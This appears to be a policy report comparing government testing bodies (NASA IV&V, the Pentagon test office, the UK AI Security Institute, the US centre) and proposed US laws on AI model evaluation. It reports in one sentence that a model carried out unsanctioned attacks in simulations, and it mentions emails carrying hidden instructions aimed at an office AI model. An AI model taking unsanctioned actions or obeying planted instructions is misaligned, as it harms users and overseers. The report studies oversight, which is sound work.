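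The Pentagon test office had stronger legal protection than the NASA programme but suffered the larger documented loss. The law helped it survive. Opponents in Congress tried and failed to abolish the office in the defence bill for 1996, and a draft provision for 2015 that would have directed it not to delay programmes unnecessarily also failed. But Hegseth was able to cut the staff without a change in the law. The director could still reject a weak test plan, but many of the staff who could identify one were gone.

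The NASA programme's best protection was a specific sum set by Congress. For 2014, Congress ordered NASA to provide at least $39.1 million for IV&V, which gave four more projects analysts. An official can check whether NASA met that figure much more easily than whether a Pentagon budget is "sufficient". But a specific sum is not enough without staff. Congress gave the Pentagon test office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programmes, but in February 2026 most of those programmes were still missing from its oversight list.

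Local support gave NASA's analysts a permanent home in Fairmont, but the money went first to the building, and NASA kept paying for it while satellites went without analysis. A politician who wants to protect jobs can be satisfied with a fully staffed building even if the analysts inside have too little money to examine the riskiest software. The Pentagon test office has no comparable building in one state whose politicians would want to defend it, and Warren of Massachusetts and Norcross of New Jersey, who wrote the August 2026 letter, belong to the minority party.

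Publication has helped outsiders notice losses, but it has not prevented them. Because the office had published the Pentagon's oversight lists, POGO could compare them and tell Congress that about 100 programmes were gone. Now that the current list requires an access card, an outside group would find the next such cut harder to detect. The US Commerce Department has likewise removed from its website details of agreements to test companies' AI models, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The NASA programme has published little about individual findings, so its funding shortage became clear mainly because an inspector general with a separate duty to report examined its accounts.

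## What access, money and independence government AI institutes have

The Pentagon test office lost most of its staff even though Congress had set out its director's powers in law. Neither the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) nor the US centre has its own statute. Their governments set them up by executive decision and can rename, redirect or shrink them the same way.

| Feature | NASA programme | Pentagon test office | UK institute | US centre |
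|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | NASA's own software rules | Act of Congress, 1983 | None of its own; part of a ministry | None of its own; part of NIST |
| Right of access | Written into each project's plan | Any Defense Department record the director considers necessary | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Power to delay a release | No known power to stop a launch | Can stop an operational test from starting, but cannot forbid full production | None | None |
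| Annual budget | $39.1 million (2014) | Perhaps $75 million after the 2025 cut | £66 million | $10 million |
| Control of leadership | NASA's management | President appoints and Senate confirms; president must give Congress reasons for a dismissal | Ministers | No permanent director; the head of NIST is acting director |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes little about individual findings | Must report to Congress every year; took its reports off the public web in 2026 | Publishes many results by choice | Stopped publishing safety reports in 2026 |

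The Pentagon budget figure assumes that Hegseth's cut was worth $300 million. The British institute, AISI, has £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, so it may now have more to spend than the Pentagon test office. But each weapons programme pays for its own trials, while AISI has to build and run its tests itself.

NASA's programme is a closer comparison because it also pays its own analysts. In 2014 it needed about $2 million to take on one more spacecraft project. At that price, the US centre's whole budget would cover five. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so each was probably a much smaller job than following a spacecraft's software through development.

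### What a customer can demand

NASA and the Pentagon buy the things they check. A purchase contract can require the builder to hand over its requirements, code and test records along with the product. If it doesn't, the customer can withhold payment, and a builder that refuses to cooperate risks losing the next contract. The Fairmont analysts depend on these contract powers when they write their access rights into a project's plan. The Pentagon's director depends on them less directly, because the office relies on the armed services to obtain a manufacturer's data.

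An AI company usually develops a model with its own or its investors' money and sells it to millions of people. A government AI institute has not commissioned the model and has no payment to withhold, so it has to ask for access. The company can decide which version the institute sees, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. Companies have even more control over private evaluation firms. They can limit those firms' access or do without their evaluations, according to an Associated Press report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación.

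The details of access matter more as companies release agents, which carry out many steps on their own. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking. An institute can record every step in its own tests, but it needs the company's help to learn what agents have done for real customers.

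Developers have reasons to give institutes access to their models. They get expert testing and perhaps an early warning, and cooperation may make compulsory rules seem less necessary. When Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) announced AISI's new name and focus in February 2025, it included a developer's promise to "continue to work closely" with the institute, which the company could withdraw. An institute that relies on goodwill also has a reason to soften its reports, since a developer could respond to a harsh one by withholding its next model. AISI did publish its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, which is some evidence that the institute has resisted this pressure, though outsiders can't tell how often it has given way.

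The institutes can test models that anyone can download without asking permission. They depend on companies' goodwill mainly for access to closed models, especially before release, when a company can still act on a warning without withdrawing a product.

Governments buy AI, which gives them some of NASA's leverage. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that AI companies want to keep winning large federal contracts. An agency could refuse to buy the invented company's office model until a government tester had examined how it responds to instructions a criminal has hidden in an email. The agency would have a weaker claim to learn what the model could do for someone planning to break into a bank, because that person would not be using the copy the agency bought. The company could also give up government sales and keep its other customers.

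One bill before Congress would use this buying power without testing. The CHINA FIREWALL Act would bar downloadable models developed in China from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk, a news service that covers government technology. Agencies would need to know only where a model came from, so the government would learn nothing from the ban about what the model can do.

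Buying also creates a conflict of interest, because the buyer wants the product delivered. For that reason, Congress put the Pentagon's test director outside the offices that buy weapons. The AI institutes avoid this conflict when they test a model the government has not ordered, but their parent departments want the AI industry to grow. The US centre belongs to the Commerce Department. DSIT announced AISI's reset a few weeks after the British government published a plan to use AI for "a decade of national renewal".

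A government can also get access by passing a law. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the federal road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Carmakers must meet those standards whether or not the government buys their cars. Several proposals in Washington would bring AI testing closer to that system.

### A startup inside a British ministry

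AISI, which calls itself "a startup in government", is formally a research organisation within DSIT, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. Ministers did not need a new law to reset it in 2025 and would not need one to do so again.

AISI's resources are much stronger than its legal position. It lists £66 million in funding per financial year, "long-term resourcing commitments", access to leading models before deployment and more than 100 technical staff, compared with just over 30 in an earlier description of the team. AISI also has priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The figure covers the whole programme, not just AISI's share, but the access should make AISI less dependent on developers for computing power when it runs a downloadable model or builds a large simulated network.

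The funding commitment is useful because Zero Energy took five months to build, and an institute that might lose its staff next spring would struggle to start such a project. However, the government has made this commitment to part of itself. Parliament approves public spending each year, and a new minister could have other priorities.

Many of AISI's staff and leaders come from the companies it checks or from the same professional circles. The institute advertises its senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. Former developers know where to look for problems and are hard to mislead, but they may overlook the same things as their old colleagues. AISI's advisory board includes national security leaders as well as the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, and its policy and strategy teams include people from the national security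 community. People with security backgrounds are more likely to start from what criminals and hostile states do.

Industry money also supports some of AISI's work. Its Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to keep advanced AI safe, and by February 2026 it had £27 million from AISI and its partners. Research Connect lists Amazon Web Services among the funders, and Amazon develops its own AI models. The money funds research grants, not evaluations of companies' models, so the risk to AISI's judgement is small. That risk would grow if AISI relied on a developer's money to pay its evaluators.

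### The US centre and the White House

The same Associated Press report, which ABC News published on 8 November 2026, described the US centre as a tiny division without a permanent leader. The centre hired a director in April, but he was fired within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

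Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. In October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information had reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time the centre lost its first director of the year, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage it.

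Both accounts rely on unnamed officials. They differ on how formal the arrangement is but agree that control was moving away from the Commerce Department. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could give the US centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Pentagon test office offers some support for the second view, since its director reports directly to the secretary of defense, who can act on a warning. If the US centre found that a new model could break into power companies' networks, an official who worked near the president's advisers might get a response the same day.

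But the Pentagon's director also reports to Congress, whose committees get the same text as the secretary. If the US centre reports to the White House and publishes nothing, a president who dislikes a finding may be able to keep it from everyone else. Reporting to the White House would be safer if Congress received the centre's findings at the same time. The centre's silence had started by August, so the move reported in October cannot by itself explain it. As of November, being closer to the White House had not brought the centre a larger budget.

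The White House has meanwhile created a Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials President Trump chose, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It began work in October with a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 120 days should run out around the middle of February 2027. Incident reports could show the centre routes to harm that its own analysts had missed, but no law backs the request, so the companies can decide how much to tell.

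Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael means treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thought this would draw attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Secret intelligence can help analysts imagine attackers, as it does for the Pentagon's threat reports. But intelligence officials may not be the best people to notice when an AI office assistant leaks its users' medical records.

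### Thirty days of voluntary access

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for voluntary government access to AI models before release. National security agencies are to build a secret set of tests for advanced hacking ability. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and participating developers are asked to give the government access to it for up to 30 days. After that, the developer can share the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, according to MeriTalk.

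The order would provide early access and a government-owned standard. Both could help with parallel threat modelling, since people with access to secret intelligence would write the tests and might include attacks that no developer had thought of. Thirty days is enough to run tests that already exist, as AISI and the US centre showed when they published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. The order includes no power to delay a release, and its tests cover only hacking. Because the tests are secret, outsiders will probably learn little from them.

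The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA sets the threshold too high, no outside expert can notice. The work is divided a little more at the Defense Department, where the Defense Intelligence Agency validates the threat reports for the Pentagon's largest programmes and the test director can question them.

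The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. One candidate is a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supplied analysts to the Pentagon test office for many years. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, so the tests could stay secret. They take no money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money.

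The assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the centres and already pays for much of their work, so the centres would be checking their own customer's judgement. Government contracts can also end suddenly, as happened to the Institute for Defense Analyses in 2025.

### Compulsory review by the NSA

The American AI Security Act would come closest to the Pentagon director's power to block a trial. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. As MeriTalk describes the bill, developers of covered models would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks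 or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

This would give a government body a legal right of access and a power to delay. The NSA would have more power at the point of release than the Pentagon's director, who cannot veto full production. The developer would also have to resubmit a model after a substantial change, which addresses the problem of testing one version and releasing another.

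Under the bill, a developer may release its model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. Suppose the NSA has one specialist team, which needs 20 days for each model, and four companies submit models on the same day. Even with the full extension, the team can finish only three reviews in 60 days, and the fourth company can release its model without one. At the Pentagon, a major programme that needs the director's signature has to wait for it, so a staff shortage delays weapons. Under this bill, a shortage would let AI models be released without a full review, so an administration could weaken the reviews by cutting the budget.

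The exception protects developers from an agency that never decides, and without it the bill would probably attract more opposition. Developers could get similar protection if a missed deadline triggered an appeal to a named official instead of an automatic release.

The bill would also leave out much of what makes the Pentagon's director independent. MeriTalk mentions no duty to publish findings or send them to Congress. The NSA might be interested in some of the hacking abilities it would assess, because they could be useful in its own intelligence work. The review would start from a fixed list of dangers, so it might miss the email attack on the invented company's office model, which uses a simple trick and doesn't require the model to have a dangerous ability.

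By mid-November the bill was with two House committees, and Gottheimer was already discussing what the next Congress might do. The bill would lapse unless both chambers passed it before the current Congress ended in early January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with newly elected Democratic majorities.

### A law for the US centre

A bill from the House science committee would give the US centre the legal basis it lacks. All the members who voted on 25 June 2026 backed it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law each year.

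Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" for the work the bill would give the centre. He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, slightly more than AISI receives, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman promised to work on the funding figure before the bill went further.

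Establishing the centre in law would make it harder to abolish or rename. Its latest name reflects an order of 29 September requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and places no duties on companies. Judging by Roll Call's account, the House bill would give the centre no power to compel access or delay a release. After the committee's vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House.

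### Who picks the auditor

Other proposals would leave most of the testing to private firms. On the same day as the order on wording, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor their models' safety. Board committees are to start reviewing compliance by 31 January 2027. Arnold & Porter suggests that such promises may gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

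An auditor hired under the accord may have better access than AISI. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor that wants another contract a reason to be lenient. In IEEE's terms, the auditor may have technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the largest companies relied on internal teams and hired evaluators.

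The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that private firms keep auditing AI developers, but that a new federal clearinghouse assign the firm for each audit. The clearinghouse would also set minimum standards and accredit the firms, and companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Because developers would no longer pick their auditors, an auditor could report bad results without losing its next job.

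The proposal would therefore provide much of the financial and managerial independence that IEEE describes. It would not create a right of access to companies that choose not to take part, and a company that expects bad results has the most reason to opt out. It also would not give the government its own analysts. If the clearinghouse's standards required every auditor to use the same list of dangers, separate firms could still all miss the same things.

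Gottheimer raises a different objection, that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The federation's other proposal partly addresses this objection, because the research centres it names already do classified work.

The federation prefers a clearinghouse partly because of two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The federation expects such decisions to erode neutral technical oversight by agencies. But the president can dismiss even the Pentagon's director and only has to explain the dismissal to Congress, and a law could set the same condition for the head of the US centre. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it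 would not escape political pressure entirely. It is still only a proposal in a September 2026 policy paper, and Congress would have to create it.

### New York's own testers

New York has gone ahead with the first US state programme for testing AI independently. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that a centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems, study their risks and give evidence to public officials. More than 80 scientists will take part, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations.

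The programme would supply researchers who work for neither the developers nor the White House. That is valuable while the US centre publishes nothing, provided the researchers can publish what they find. They would have no privileged access and could study only what companies make public. They could test a model only after its public release, so they couldn't warn the company beforehand or make it wait.

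New York's RAISE Act will give government AI institutes more information about developers' safety practices. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. From then on they must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The frameworks should reveal some of each developer's threat model, which the institutes' scientists could compare with their own if they write theirs first. The law does not give them access to unreleased models.

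In Congress, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a wider AI bill that would establish the US centre in law but override many state AI laws. If it overrode New York's RAISE Act, the Binghamton scientists would lose much of the information that the state is about to require for them.
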